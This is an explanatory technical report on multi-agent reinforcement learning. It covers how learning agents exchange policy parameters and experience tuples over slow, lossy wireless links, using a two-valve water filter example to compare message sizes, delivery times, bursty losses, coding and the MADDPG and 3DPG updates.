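# Sending policy parameters or experience data between learning agents over limited, lossy channels

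## Background: what learning agents share over a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, so each agent's actions affect the others' results. Agents that exchange information while they learn can learn faster than agents that work alone, but agents on separate machines have to send that information over a network. They mainly send their policies, which are the rules they use to choose actions, and records of their experience. Both kinds of data share the same link, and real links are slow and lose messages.

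### Two valves on a water filter

*Multi-agent Policy Gradient Algorithms for Cyber-physical Systems with Lossy Communication* by Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl (2022) gives the example of a water filter with two valves. Agent 1 controls the valve that lets water in from a main line, and agent 2 controls the valve that lets it out. The agents can communicate only over a wireless link. Each time slot lasts one second. At the start, neither agent has a model of how the filter behaves or of how the other agent will set its valve.

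The state describes the situation at a given moment. Here it consists of the flow in the main line, which agent 1 can measure, and the water level in the filter, which agent 2 can measure. An action is what an agent does in one slot, in this case choosing a valve setting from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The reward is a number that scores the outcome. Redder and colleagues wanted the filter to stay about half full, never run dry or overflow, and let through as much water as possible. Their reward therefore adds a small bonus for inflow to a term that equals 1 when the filter is exactly half full and falls to 0 as it empties or overflows. Both agents receive the same reward.

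An agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The filter agents multiply a reward by 0.95 for each second until it arrives, so a reward fourteen seconds away counts about half as much as one now.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the state. The rule is now usually a neural network, and the policy parameters are the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Agents share a policy by sending these numbers. In simulation, the two filter agents ended up with complementary policies. During a period of heavy flow in the main line, agent 1 partly closed the inlet while agent 2 fully opened the outlet.

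An experience tuple records an agent's state, action, reward and next state. For example, agent 2 might record that it opened its valve to 0.8 when the filter was 70 per cent full, that the reward was roughly 0.5, and that the filter was 68 per cent full a second later. This tuple leaves out agent 1's action, which also affected the new level. A joint tuple holds the states and actions of all agents at one time step. No agent can record a joint tuple alone, so each has to send the others its own part.

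In the simulation, both agents can read the flow and the water level, so the main information each lacks is the other's valve setting. Redder and colleagues chose this setup to separate the effect of a bad link on learning from the effect of limited observations on acting. If agent 1 never saw the water level, it could learn only very cautious settings, however good the link.

### How an agent learns from its records

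An agent usually stores its tuples in a replay buffer, a collection of past experience that it samples at random for training. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two main reasons. Consecutive tuples are similar, and a network that trains on them in order tends to specialise in the latest situation and forget earlier ones. Random sampling breaks up these sequences. The buffer also lets the agent learn from each tuple many times, which matters when experience is hard to collect.

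The filter agents use an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy network, which chooses the valve setting. The critic is a separate network that estimates the expected return from a state and the actions of all agents. A training step at agent 1 goes roughly as follows. The agent draws 128 joint tuples from its buffer. For each one, it computes the critic's estimate for the recorded state and valve settings and compares it with a better-informed estimate, which is the reward received plus 0.95 times the critic's estimate for the next state. It adjusts the critic's weights to narrow the gap, then adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Both calculations need an assumption about what agent 2 would do in the sampled states, which is one reason agent 1 may benefit from a copy of agent 2's policy. After training, agent 1 needs only its actor to run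 the valve.

### Why not train everything in one place?

Learning agents would not need to exchange parameters or experience if one computer had all the information. The most direct way to arrange this is a central program that receives every agent's observations and sends each agent its action. This scales badly because the program has to choose among combinations of actions. If each agent controlled a valve with ten positions, there would be 100 combinations for two agents and ten billion for ten.

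At the other extreme, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its surroundings. This requires no communication, and Albrecht and colleagues report that it often does well in practice. In their test, two independent learners collected nearly all the items in a grid game, though with three agents and three items the learners collected only about half. The weakness is that each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn, a problem called non-stationarity. If agent 2 learns to open its outlet sooner, the same inlet setting in the same conditions gives agent 1 a different result, and agent 1 cannot tell why.

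The popular compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents train with shared information and then act on their own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) defines shared information broadly to include other agents' policies, network parameters, joint value estimates, and anything else an agent will lack when it acts. It is convenient to give this information to a critic, because the critic isn't needed after training.

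MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a well-known method of this type, needs the policies and actions of all agents and the full state, without delays or gaps. In *3DPG*, Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl (2022) argue that this is reasonable only with an accurate simulator or a network free of errors and delays. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) observe in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* that training typically takes place in a simulator. Where a good simulator exists, it is probably the right tool, and it avoids most of the difficulty with channels.

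No such simulator exists for a filter whose behaviour is unknown, so the agents have to learn on the real equipment. A central trainer would need every measurement and valve setting in each time slot, and would have to send new policies back. Benjamin and Abate (2023) list the standard objections in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*: the central machine is a bottleneck for computing and communication, and the whole system stops if it crashes. Their example is a city whose self-driving cars all depend on one server. Pi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication in Network Management* that when reports arrive late, a central controller may never have complete information about the current state.

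The remaining option is for agents to train locally and send each other what they can. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) formalized this as a network with no central controller, whose links may change over time. Links change when, for instance, a robot drives out of range or a battery runs low. In *3DPG*, which takes this approach, each agent keeps its own actor and critic and trains them on the policies and joint tuples it has received so far.

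The benefit of this exchange depends on the case. Benjamin and Abate studied very large populations of interchangeable agents and proved that the guarantees on how much experience their networked method needs lie between those for central and independent learning. In their experiments, the method often came close to central learning. Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, let agents share critic parameters with their neighbours on a task where two to ten agents spread out over landmarks, and sharing did not beat the same method without it. Even the version without sharing assumed that every agent could see the true actions of all the others, so the test covers only what parameter messages add when agents already have that part of each joint tuple.

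### Messages for learning and messages for acting

Much of the literature on "communication" between learning agents is about messages that help an agent choose its next action, rather than the sharing of policy parameters or experience data. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is an early example, in which agents learn what to tell each other while they act. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement, where agents broadcast during both training and execution, and a message can encode what a teammate sees at that moment. According to Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, most methods in their field use messages during execution, while researchers usually assume that agents exchange information during centralised training without formally specifying how.

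The damage from a lost message depends on whether the receiving agent uses it to act or to learn. Suppose agent 2 sends agent 1 the current water level so that agent 1 can set its valve. If the message is lost, agent 1 makes a worse decision that second, and a copy that arrives a minute later is useless for that decision. If agent 2 instead sends policy parameters or its part of a joint tuple and that message is lost, agent 1 keeps running its valve as before and only learns a little more slowly. Bolliger and colleagues make this property explicit in their method, where agents send critic parameters over the network but don't need the network to act.

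This report covers the messages that agents use for learning, which carry policy parameters or experience tuples. These messages are not limited to a training phase that ends before the agents start work, because agents that learn on real equipment act and learn at the same time. Messages are therefore classified by how the agents use them, and a single water-level reading could be used for both acting and learning.

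The choice between sharing policies and sharing experience is older than deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had simulated hunters chase prey on a grid and let them share current sightings, episodes (runs of past experience) or learned policies. The hunters used shared sightings to choose their actions, which helped when they could see far enough and interfered with training when they could not. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning, but the hunters ended up no better than ones that had learned alone. Tan found no conclusive winner between episodes and policies, but noted that agents can share policies only if they are alike, whereas an agent can learn from the episodes of a different kind of agent as long as it can interpret them. His policies were small tables that took little data to send, while neural network policies take much more.

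Most later applied work has not followed this up. Pi and colleagues tabulate 28 network management systems, of which 15 exchange mainly states and 21 have no entry for limited bandwidth or link noise.

### A new policy replaces the old one, while tuples add up

The water-filter scheme of Redder and colleagues handles policies and experience tuples differently. Agent 1 needs only agent 2's newest policy, so if version 50 is still waiting to be sent when version 51 is ready, agent 2 can delete version 50. Old tuples remain useful because a record from an hour ago still shows what the filter did under those valve settings, and agent 1 can train on it alongside a record from a minute ago. Each agent therefore keeps a backlog of unsent tuples and sends them when the link allows.

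Message size also favors sending data. A filter policy consists of about 4,500 numbers, while the missing part of a joint tuple is a single valve setting. Instead of one policy update that is soon out of date, an agent could send thousands of pieces of data that stay useful. But without a recent policy, agent 1 trains against behavior its partner has since changed. Redder and colleagues write that it is unclear how to weigh the two transmissions against each other, and in their experiments they gave each about half of the link.

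Stored experience can become outdated as other agents learn. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with two agents learning chess. Agent 1 wins for a while with a weak opening because agent 2 has not yet found the reply. Even after agent 2 finds it, agent 1 keeps learning to play the opening from the old wins in its buffer. The usual remedy is a smaller buffer, which discards old records sooner. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead disables the replay buffer entirely.

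Joint tuples largely avoid this problem. In the chess example, agent 1 stores only its own moves, but the results also depend on agent 2's behaviour, so the record becomes misleading when that behaviour changes. A joint tuple from the water filter lists both valve settings, so the same flow, starting level and settings would lead to the same next level today, whatever agent 2 has since learned. The assumption about what agent 2 does next can go out of date, but the filter agents' method takes it from the latest copy of agent 2's policy. Old joint tuples can still be a poor sample, for example if they mostly show a nearly empty filter that the agents no longer allow to happen. They can also mislead if the recorded state leaves out something that matters. These faults are milder than being wrong about the partner, but they make a tuple somewhat less useful over time.

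### Bandwidth, packet loss and age

In machine learning, bandwidth often loosely means the amount of data a link can carry per second. Radio engineers use the word for the width of the frequency band, which limits that amount. Networks split long messages into packets, and packet loss is the failure of some of them to arrive. On wireless links, interference is a frequent cause. A sender can resend a lost packet, but this takes time and capacity. Packet loss affects policies more than tuples because a filter policy fills many time slots and agent 1 has to wait for all of its pieces, whereas hundreds of tuples fit into one slot and each is usable by itself.

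Age of information measures how out of date a receiver's information is. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it as the time since the sender generated the freshest update that has arrived. Suppose agent 2 produces a version of its policy at second 100 and the last piece reaches agent 1 at second 116. Agent 1's copy is then 16 seconds old, and with no newer version it is 30 seconds old at second 130. If a version produced at second 125 arrives at second 131, the age drops to 6 seconds. The first version's delay is fixed at 16 seconds, but the age grows until a newer version arrives.

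Age as a measure comes from work on systems that send time-stamped status reports, where the receiver wants reports that are as timely as limited resources allow. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work. Age suits a copy of another agent's policy, which is very much like a status report. It is less useful for tuples, because a joint tuple that arrives ten minutes late has lost little of its value. For the replay buffer, it matters more how many tuples arrive, and which ones.

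## Measuring the channel and the size of each message

How old a policy copy gets and how fast a replay buffer fills both depend on how much data gets through the link. A first estimate needs only the number of bits that a successful time slot carries and the success probability λ, the chance that a transmission in a given slot arrives. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Practical Communication Strategies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work on communicating agents used unrealistic models of wireless links, such as perfect transmission. Real transmissions fail because of weak signals, interference and agents that send at the same time.

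### From a radio signal to two numbers

A receiver can decode a message only if the signal is strong enough relative to interference and noise. The usual measure is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which is the received signal power divided by the combined power of other transmitters and background noise. For the water filter's link, Redder and colleagues assume that a slot succeeds if the SINR is at least a fixed threshold β and otherwise delivers nothing. They set β to 7, so the signal has to be at least seven times as strong as the interference and noise combined.

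The threshold also limits the data rate. Shannon's bound gives the highest rate R at which a channel can carry data reliably:

R < B log₂(1 + β)

B is the width of the frequency band, 10 MHz in the water-filter case. With a threshold β of 7, log₂(1 + β) is 3, so the ceiling is 30 Mbit/s. Redder and colleagues assume a working rate of 19 Mbit/s, well below it. Redder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with unbounded Stochastic Information Delays* (2024), rearranges the formula to show that a rate R needs β > 2^(R/B) − 1. For 19 Mbit/s over 10 MHz this is about 2.7, so a threshold of 7 is cautious. The number of bits per slot is the rate times the slot length, so a one-millisecond slot at 19 Mbit/s carries 19,000 bits.

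The two numbers pull against each other, because a faster rate needs a higher threshold and fewer slots will reach it. Suppose a signal arrives with 1 unit of power, while interference and noise vary around an average of 0.1 (with an exponential distribution, a common simple model of fading). If the sender could reach the Shannon ceiling over 10 MHz, the trade-off would look like this:

| Threshold β | Rate in a successful slot (Mbit/s) | Success probability λ | Average rate (Mbit/s) |
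|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.96 | 19.3 |
| 7 | 30 | 0.76 | 22.8 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.49 | 19.5 |

On this made-up link a threshold of 7 is the best of the four, even though about a quarter of the slots fail.

However, the best average rate is not always best for learning. In *Federated Learning for Remote IoT over LPWAN*, Bandaru, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated seven devices that jointly train a model to spot faulty sensor signals from a bridge. The devices exchange model parameters over LoRa, a slow long-range radio technology with a setting that trades speed for range. Choosing the setting to suit the device with the most data gave the shortest training rounds, but accuracy levelled off at about 68 per cent. Settings that took every device's link into account reached about 83 per cent. Each device held the only examples of one type of signal, so accuracy fell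 whenever a distant device dropped out. Since λ is defined for a pair of devices, agents should measure it separately for each link.

### How much interference a link can tolerate

Agents can sometimes tell that a link will work at least some of the time before they have a good estimate of λ. Redder and colleagues require the signal power p to be greater than β times the average interference-plus-noise power, E[I], which guarantees that λ is above zero.

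A slot succeeds when p/I is at least β, which is the same as I being at most p/β. With a power of 1 and a threshold of 7, the link tolerates interference up to about 0.14. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative cannot often be far above its own average. Here it gives

P(slot fails) ≤ β E[I] / p

If the average interference is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.7, so at most 70 per cent of slots fail and λ is at least 0.3. The true value of λ may be much higher. In the table above, it is 0.76 for the same power, average interference and threshold.

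The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If interference is zero in nine slots out of ten and 10 in the tenth, its average is 1, far above the limit of 0.14, yet λ is 0.9. An agent should therefore test a link that fails the condition before ruling it out.

In practice the received signal varies too. Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl (2021), in *Practical sufficient conditions for convergence of distributed optimisation algorithms over communication networks*, extend the result to this case by proving that λ is positive if the average received signal exceeds β times the average interference plus noise. The receiver can estimate both averages locally and report them to the sender, which then sets its power accordingly in at least a small fraction of slots. However, an agent that raises its power adds interference for the others, so agents in a crowded network may not all be able to meet the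 condition this way.

### The size of a policy and of a tuple

The size of a policy message is the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter. The filter agents' policy has 4,544 parameters, and Redder and colleagues allow 64 bits for each, so the message is 290,816 bits. Most of the parameters (4,096) are connections between the network's two layers of 64 units, so doubling the width of both layers would make the message nearly four times as large.

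Message size also depends on which network an agent sends. The filter agents' critic has layers of 256 and 128 units and about 34,000 parameters, so sending it would take more than seven times as many bits as sending the policy. Agents that share critics, as in the method of Bolliger and colleagues, need to allow for the critic's size.

A tuple message can be much smaller than a policy. Each filter agent sends only its valve setting, one 64-bit number. A slot of about 19,000 bits holds roughly 300 settings. Each agent chooses one setting per second, so one successful slot can carry about five minutes of an agent's settings. Sending one policy takes 16 slots, enough for about 4,800 settings.

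That ratio is unusually favourable to data. Redder's thesis also considers two agents that move around a plane to cover three landmarks, each sending its own observations as well as its action. Each slot carries 15,000 bits. A policy needs at least three slots, which could instead hold 33 tuples. The ratio thus drops from thousands to 33, partly because the policy is smaller but mainly because each tuple is much larger. Some of that size is avoidable, because each tuple includes the next state, which is also the first state of the following tuple. An agent sending consecutive tuples therefore needs to send each state only once.

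### How long a policy takes to arrive

Suppose a policy takes ℓ successful slots to send. If each slot succeeds independently with probability λ, one success takes 1/λ slots on average, so the whole policy takes ℓ/λ slots on average. The delivery time follows a negative binomial distribution, which *Status updates through M/G/1/1 queues with HARQ* (2017) uses for status reports that need a fixed number of symbols to get through.

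The water filter policy is 290,816 bits. At about 19,000 bits per slot, it needs 15.3 slots, so ℓ is 16. Redder and colleagues tried success probabilities λ from 1 down to 1/32. Sending a policy takes 16 slots at λ = 1, an average of 32 at λ = 1/2, and an average of 512 at λ = 1/32. At λ = 1/32 the standard deviation is about 126 slots, so a delivery that takes 400 or 650 slots would not be unusual.

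How long this is in seconds is less clear. At 19 Mbit/s, a slot must last about one millisecond if it holds about 300 samples and 16 slots hold a policy. But the simulated filter advances in one-second steps, and the link gets one chance of success per step. A full second at 19 Mbit/s would be enough to send 65 complete policies.

These figures are consistent only if each agent gets about one millisecond of airtime per second, perhaps because many other devices share the channel. In that case, 512 slots last eight and a half minutes, and the link carries at most 19 kbit/s on average, or about 600 bit/s at λ = 1/32. If the agents could transmit every millisecond, 512 slots would take half a second, and a new policy would usually arrive before either valve moved again. The simulation corresponds to the slow link, so its training results apply to a channel about a thousand times slower than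 the quoted 19 Mbit/s.

### When losses come in bursts

The formula ℓ/λ relies on independent losses. Real losses tend to cluster, because whatever blocks the signal in one slot, such as a truck, is probably still there in the next. The standard model of clustered losses, the Gilbert-Elliott model, switches at random between a good state and a bad state. As Krishnamachari and Gutierrez recount in *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott* (2026), Gilbert introduced it to study bursts of noise on telephone circuits, and Elliott used it to evaluate error-correcting codes.

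In the simplest two-state model, every slot in the good state succeeds and every slot in the bad state fails. The channel then has two parameters, the probability b that a good slot is followed by a bad one and the probability g that a bad slot is followed by a good one. Runs of good slots last 1/b slots on average, runs of bad slots last 1/g, and the long-run share of good slots is g/(g + b). More general versions give each state its own loss rate. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) combines such a version with a maximum message length per slot, and notes that independent loss is a special case.

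A link whose good runs average 100 slots and whose bad runs average 300 has a long-run λ of 1/4. Under independent loss with the same λ, a filter policy would take 64 slots on average. On the bursty link, a policy that is ready to send at a random moment takes about 286 slots on average, because three times out of four the agent has to wait for a bad run to end. About a fifth of policies arrive in the minimum of 16 slots, and most of the rest take hundreds of slots.

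An agent that sends policies back to back still completes one every 64 slots on average, so ℓ/λ still predicts long-run throughput correctly. But it mispredicts how long a particular policy waits, which matters for the policy's age. Tuples are less affected, because an agent can send hundreds from its backlog in the first good slot.

Krishnamachari and Gutierrez also derive the two-state model from a signal whose strength drifts gradually, marking each slot good or bad according to whether the strength is above a threshold. The model can exactly match the chance of switching from one slot to the next, but it only approximates the lengths of the runs of good and bad slots. The real process has a longer memory, because a signal that has just crossed the threshold is probably still close to it, and so is more likely to cross back than one that has been strong for a while.

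### What to do with a half-received policy

When only part of a policy arrives, the simplest fix is to resend the rest. *Joint Optimization for Federated Learning and Transmission over Unreliable Wireless Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The sender splits the model into packets and adds a short checksum to each. The receiver uses the checksums to detect damaged packets, and the sender resends those packets up to a set limit.

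The formula ℓ/λ is correct only if each successful slot delivers a missing piece, so the sender needs feedback from the receiver to know what to retransmit. Without feedback, it could only repeat all 16 pieces in a loop, and many slots would deliver pieces that the receiver already had. At λ = 1/32, this would take about 1,700 slots on average instead of 512. The sender must also finish sending one policy before it sends anything else, as in the scheme of Redder and colleagues. The filter agents adjust their policies at every step, so an agent that dropped a half-sent policy for each new version would never deliver one.

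Coding across packets avoids the need to know which pieces are missing. Bandaru and colleagues turn k pieces into a larger number n of coded pieces, each a mixture of the originals, and the receiver can rebuild the update from any k of them. If each piece arrives with probability λ, the chance of rebuilding it is the chance of at least k successes in n tries:

P(delivered) = Σ C(n, l) λ^l (1 − λ)^(n−l), summed over l from k to n

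With twice as many coded pieces as the original has, a filter policy would be sent as 32 pieces, any 16 of which are enough to recover it. When each piece arrives with probability λ = 3/4, the policy gets through 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for sending the 16 uncoded pieces once. The coded policy's success rate falls to 57 per cent at λ = 1/2 and 0.2 per cent at λ = 1/4, so the sender needs a decent estimate of λ to choose how many pieces to send.

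*Timely Updates over an Erasure Channel* (Yates, Najm and colleagues, 2017) compared this kind of fixed redundancy with rateless coding, which sends coded symbols until enough have arrived. For one receiver, fixed redundancy matched to the loss rate kept the information equally fresh and needed no feedback. With more receivers, it did better than waiting until all of them had the update. *Rateless Coding for Efficient Model Broadcast in Federated Learning* (2026) applies rateless coding to a server that broadcasts a model over a link with good and bad states.

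Bursts weaken both coding and plain repetition, because one bad run can wipe out the original and its copies. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tested this with cooperating agents that had to reach waypoints. With 80 per cent of messages lost independently, agents that sent redundant copies reached 21.9 per cent of waypoints, against 10.0 per cent without redundancy. Under bursty loss the figures were 17.5 and 8.3 per cent. The exact differences deserve little weight, because the agents used these messages to act rather than to learn and the bursty test covered only 30 episodes. Spreading the copies over longer than a typical bad run is the obvious countermeasure, though it makes each policy older when it arrives.

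The remaining option is to use whatever parts have arrived. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2026), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links*, study devices that all train the same kind of model and average their parameters. A device that receives part of a neighbour's model fills the gaps with its own values. This biases the average, because a neighbour whose link loses 30 per cent of the pieces has 30 per cent less influence on it. They correct the bias by giving more weight to neighbours with poor links. They prefer this approach to coding partly because coding requires extra packets, citing an earlier scheme that added 172 per cent.

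The filter agents cannot copy this directly. Agent 1's own policy controls the inlet, so its parameters cannot replace missing parts of agent 2's outlet policy. Agent 1 could fill the gaps from its last complete copy of agent 2's policy, but the result would mix parameters from two versions, a combination agent 2 never ran. This is probably harmless when the versions barely differ, but risky early in training, when the policy changes quickly.

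### Common costing errors

Headers are easy to forget because they add little to large messages. An ordinary internet packet (UDP over IPv4) has 28 bytes of headers, or 224 bits. That is about 1 per cent of a 19,000-bit slot, and a filter policy still fits in 16 slots. But an agent that sent each valve setting in its own packet would send 288 bits for every 64 bits of data. The receiver also has to know which second each setting belongs to. A 32-bit time stamp on every setting would cut the number of settings per slot from about 300 to about 200, while one stamp for a batch of consecutive settings would barely reduce it.

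Precision matters more. Neural networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, which shrink the filter policy to 145,408 bits and 8 slots, halving every delivery time. Reducing precision further is a way to compress messages. A comparison in slots per policy means little without the number of bits per parameter. Redder's landmark case includes slot counts but not bits per parameter, and its three slots of 15,000 bits could hold about 700 parameters at 64 bits each or 1,400 at 32 bits.

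Messages that contain only some of the parameters also have to include their positions. In the bridge study, a full update takes 8,420 kB, and each device sends only the largest 0.1 per cent of the values. These 2,106 numbers take 16.8 kB with their positions. Cutting each value from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the message only to 10.6 kB, because the positions still take the same space. Lossless compression then reduces it to about 5 kB, and the coding described above doubles the amount transmitted. An estimate of message size should include everything the algorithm sends, but the 8,420 kB figure appears to cover only one set of the trained parameters. The training method also has each device return a second set of the same length to correct for differences between datasets.

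Another mistake is to count retransmissions twice, or not at all. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) defines its loss rate as the loss that remains after the radio's own error correction and retransmission. An agent that measures λ this way should not add those retransmissions again, but it must use the lower data rate that results from them.

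Finally, many estimates of communication load assume that losses are independent without checking. *Partially-Observable Transmission Control for UAV-Enabled Federated Learning in IoT Networks* (2026) calls this the standard assumption, and the water-filter experiments also make it, although Redder's thesis calls it unrealistic. An agent can test the assumption during operation by logging which slots succeed. The share of successes estimates λ. If losses are independent, the average run of failures should last about 1/λ slots, or four slots when λ is 1/4. On the bursty link described earlier, which has the same λ, the average run would last 300 slots.

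## Deciding what the agents need from each other

Counting slots shows how much of the channel a message uses, but the message's value to the agent that receives it depends on why the agents share. The agents on the water filter share because each valve changes what the other valve's settings achieve. If there were instead ten identical filters in ten buildings, each with a fixed outlet and one agent at the inlet, no agent would affect another's water. Those agents would share because ten agents collect experience ten times as fast as one.

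Two questions settle most cases. The first is whether agent 1's results would change if agent 2 behaved differently. If so, agent 1 can't interpret its own records without agent 2's part of them, and it also needs some idea of how agent 2 acts now. The second is whether both agents face the same kind of situation with the same controls and the same goal. If so, agent 1 can learn from agent 2's records as if they were its own.

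With the shared filter, the agents need to send some of both policies and tuples, because each is much less useful without the other. Agent 1 can run its copy of agent 2's policy on a past moment only if it knows what agent 2 could see then. A joint tuple shows what agent 2 did at that moment, but not what it would do now. With the ten separate filters, a copy of another agent's policy and a batch of its tuples pass on the same experience, so the agents can send whichever improves learning more per bit.

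### Agents that affect each other

MADDPG and 3DPG, the two actor-critic methods introduced earlier, train the critic in the same way. For each joint tuple, agent 1 moves the critic's estimate towards

r + γ Q₁(s′, π₁(s₁′), π₂(s₂′))

Here r is agent 1's reward, γ is the discount factor, Q₁ is agent 1's critic and s′ is the next state. Each policy, π₁ and π₂, acts on the part of the state that its own agent sees. Agent 1 needs a version of π₂ to compute the last term.

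The methods differ in how they train the actor. Agent 1 wants to change its policy parameters φ₁ so that the critic's estimate for a sampled state goes up. With two agents, the directions of change are

MADDPG: ∇φ₁ π₁(s₁) · ∇a₁ Q₁(s, π₁(s₁), a₂)

3DPG: ∇φ₁ π₁(s₁) · ∇a₁ Q₁(s, π₁(s₁), π₂(s₂))

The right-hand factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as agent 1 opens its valve a little further. The left-hand factor translates that slope into changes of the parameters. Only the last argument differs. MADDPG inserts a₂, the setting that agent 2 chose at the time of the record. 3DPG inserts the setting that agent 2's latest known policy would choose in the same state. The formulas translate into these needs:

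| Training step | What agent 1 takes from the joint tuple | What it takes from agent 2's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, both methods | States, both actions, next states | Agent 2's action in the next state |
| Actor, MADDPG | States and agent 2's action | Nothing |
| Actor, 3DPG | States only | Agent 2's action in the sampled state |

Agent 1 can learn a different setting depending on whether it uses agent 2's recorded actions or a copy of its current policy. Suppose that at some water level the best inlet setting is the one that matches the outlet, and agent 1's critic has learned this as Q₁ = −(a₁ − a₂)². Agent 2 now opens the outlet to 0.8 at that level, but half of the records come from an earlier period when it used 0.4. The MADDPG update averages the critic's slope over those records, so agent 1 settles at 0.6, which matches neither outlet setting. A 3DPG agent with a current copy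 of agent 2's policy settles at 0.8.

Exploration has a similar effect. Learning agents add random noise to their actions to try things that their policies would not yet choose, and the records include this noise. In this example, noise that is symmetric around 0.8 averages out. But if agent 2's policy is to open the outlet fully, the noise can only push the setting below 1. The records might then average 0.9, and agent 1 would learn to match a setting that agent 2 never intends. Redder and colleagues note more generally that MADDPG agents learn policies that also suit partners who act at random. They find that the two methods have the same properties in the long run if exploration eventually stops. In practice, training often ends before old behaviour has left the buffer.

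The noise argument is weaker for agents that learn on real equipment and never stop exploring. Their partners always act with noise, so an agent that allows for it is responding to how they actually behave. A 3DPG agent could get the same effect by adding simulated noise to the output of its copy of the partner's policy, if it knows how much noise the partner uses. The argument about outdated behaviour still applies in full.

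However, 3DPG has the advantage only while the policy copy is fresher than the typical record. If agent 1's copy of agent 2's policy dates from the period of 0.4, the 3DPG agent settles at 0.4, which is further off than MADDPG's 0.6. The copy is usually fresh enough. The agents in Redder and colleagues' particle experiments have buffers of 20,000 tuples, so with one new tuple per step, the average record in a full buffer is 10,000 steps old. A copy several hundred steps old is still far more recent.

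Fresh policies also have a drawback. When agent 1 receives agent 2's new policy, it recomputes agent 2's action for every state in its training sample, so the whole update shifts at once. If the change was a mistake that agent 2 soon corrects, agent 1 has adapted to it unnecessarily. With recorded actions, the change reaches agent 1 only through new tuples, which make up 5 per cent of a full buffer of 20,000 after 1,000 steps. The original argument for MADDPG was that recorded actions remove the non-stationarity that other learners cause. Redder and colleagues think this is not wholly true, because recorded actions only smooth and delay the changes. They expected 3DPG to learn faster and to vary more during training.

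### Does MADDPG save the policy messages?

MADDPG agents can't avoid sending policies by using recorded actions, because the critic still evaluates the other agents' policies in the next state. Using recorded actions in the actor update saves some computation but doesn't reduce what the agents must send.

Not every method with a centralised critic needs the other agents' policies. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, trace the requirement to the particular way MADDPG's critic works, and give COMA as a method that does not have it. They also describe a way to avoid it in MADDPG, by having each agent learn an approximation of its partners' policies instead of receiving them.

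Fitting a model of the partner's policy could suit a slow link well, because the joint tuples already contain the training data. Agent 1 has agent 2's past situations and valve settings, so it can fit a small network that predicts the settings from the situations. On the water filter, sending agent 2's last five minutes of settings takes a sixteenth of the data needed to send its policy, and those settings might be enough to fit a smooth function of two measurements. The fitted model would still lag behind the real policy, and it would be unreliable in situations that didn't occur in those five minutes. An exact copy covers every situation, including those that agent 1 samples from an hour ago. If the partner's policy is large but its behaviour is simple, the fitted model is probably the better choice.

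Agents may also need to share rewards. In 3DPG, each agent trains its critic on its own reward, so the agents exchange only states and actions. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) covers agents that can't see even their local reward functions until they communicate with a shared data buffer, and so can't estimate values locally. For the filter, adding a 64-bit reward to each record would double the size of a message that otherwise holds only a valve setting.

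### Testing old actions against current policies

Redder and colleagues compared the two updates directly in their first particle experiment, which uses the task with two agents and three landmarks. The landmarks' positions change from episode to episode. In the basic version both agents receive the reward

exp(−average closest distance to the landmarks)

which is near 1 when the agents cover the landmarks well and falls towards 0 as they move away. In this version the researchers saw no significant difference between MADDPG and 3DPG. They put this down to the reward, which depends only on where the agents are. An agent that misjudges what its partner is doing at that instant loses little.

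They then made the agents coordinate by multiplying the reward by

exp(−angle between the agents' orientations)

If the angle is in radians, two agents keep the full reward when they face the same way, about 21 per cent of it when they are at right angles, and about 4 per cent when they face opposite ways. Each agent now has to know which way its partner will turn, and a record of the partner's past turns, which include noise, predicts this poorly.

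Each method trained with 10 random seeds, for 1,500 epochs of 25 steps (37,500 steps) per seed. Both had immediate access to all data and all policies, so no message was lost or late. With the alignment term, 3DPG found better policies sooner, and its results varied more during training, as Redder and colleagues had predicted.

This is decent evidence for the mechanism, since the gap appeared when the reward began to depend on simultaneous actions. It's weaker evidence of how large the gap is. Redder and colleagues present the results as learning curves for a single task with two agents, and they designed the alignment term to bring out the difference. Both methods used settings from a rough search, and a different buffer size or noise schedule could widen or narrow the gap. A smaller buffer should help MADDPG.

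Agents that must cooperate may not always need each other's data to learn. Maisonhaute and colleagues had two hunters chase a randomly moving prey that they could catch only if both came close, and compared MADDPG with plain DDPG, in which each hunter learns only from its own records. Over ten seeds, the two methods had similar median total reward, share of episodes with a capture and time to capture, though MADDPG's results varied less. Much of the reward came from each hunter's own distance to the prey, so a hunter that ignored its partner could still learn most of what it needed.

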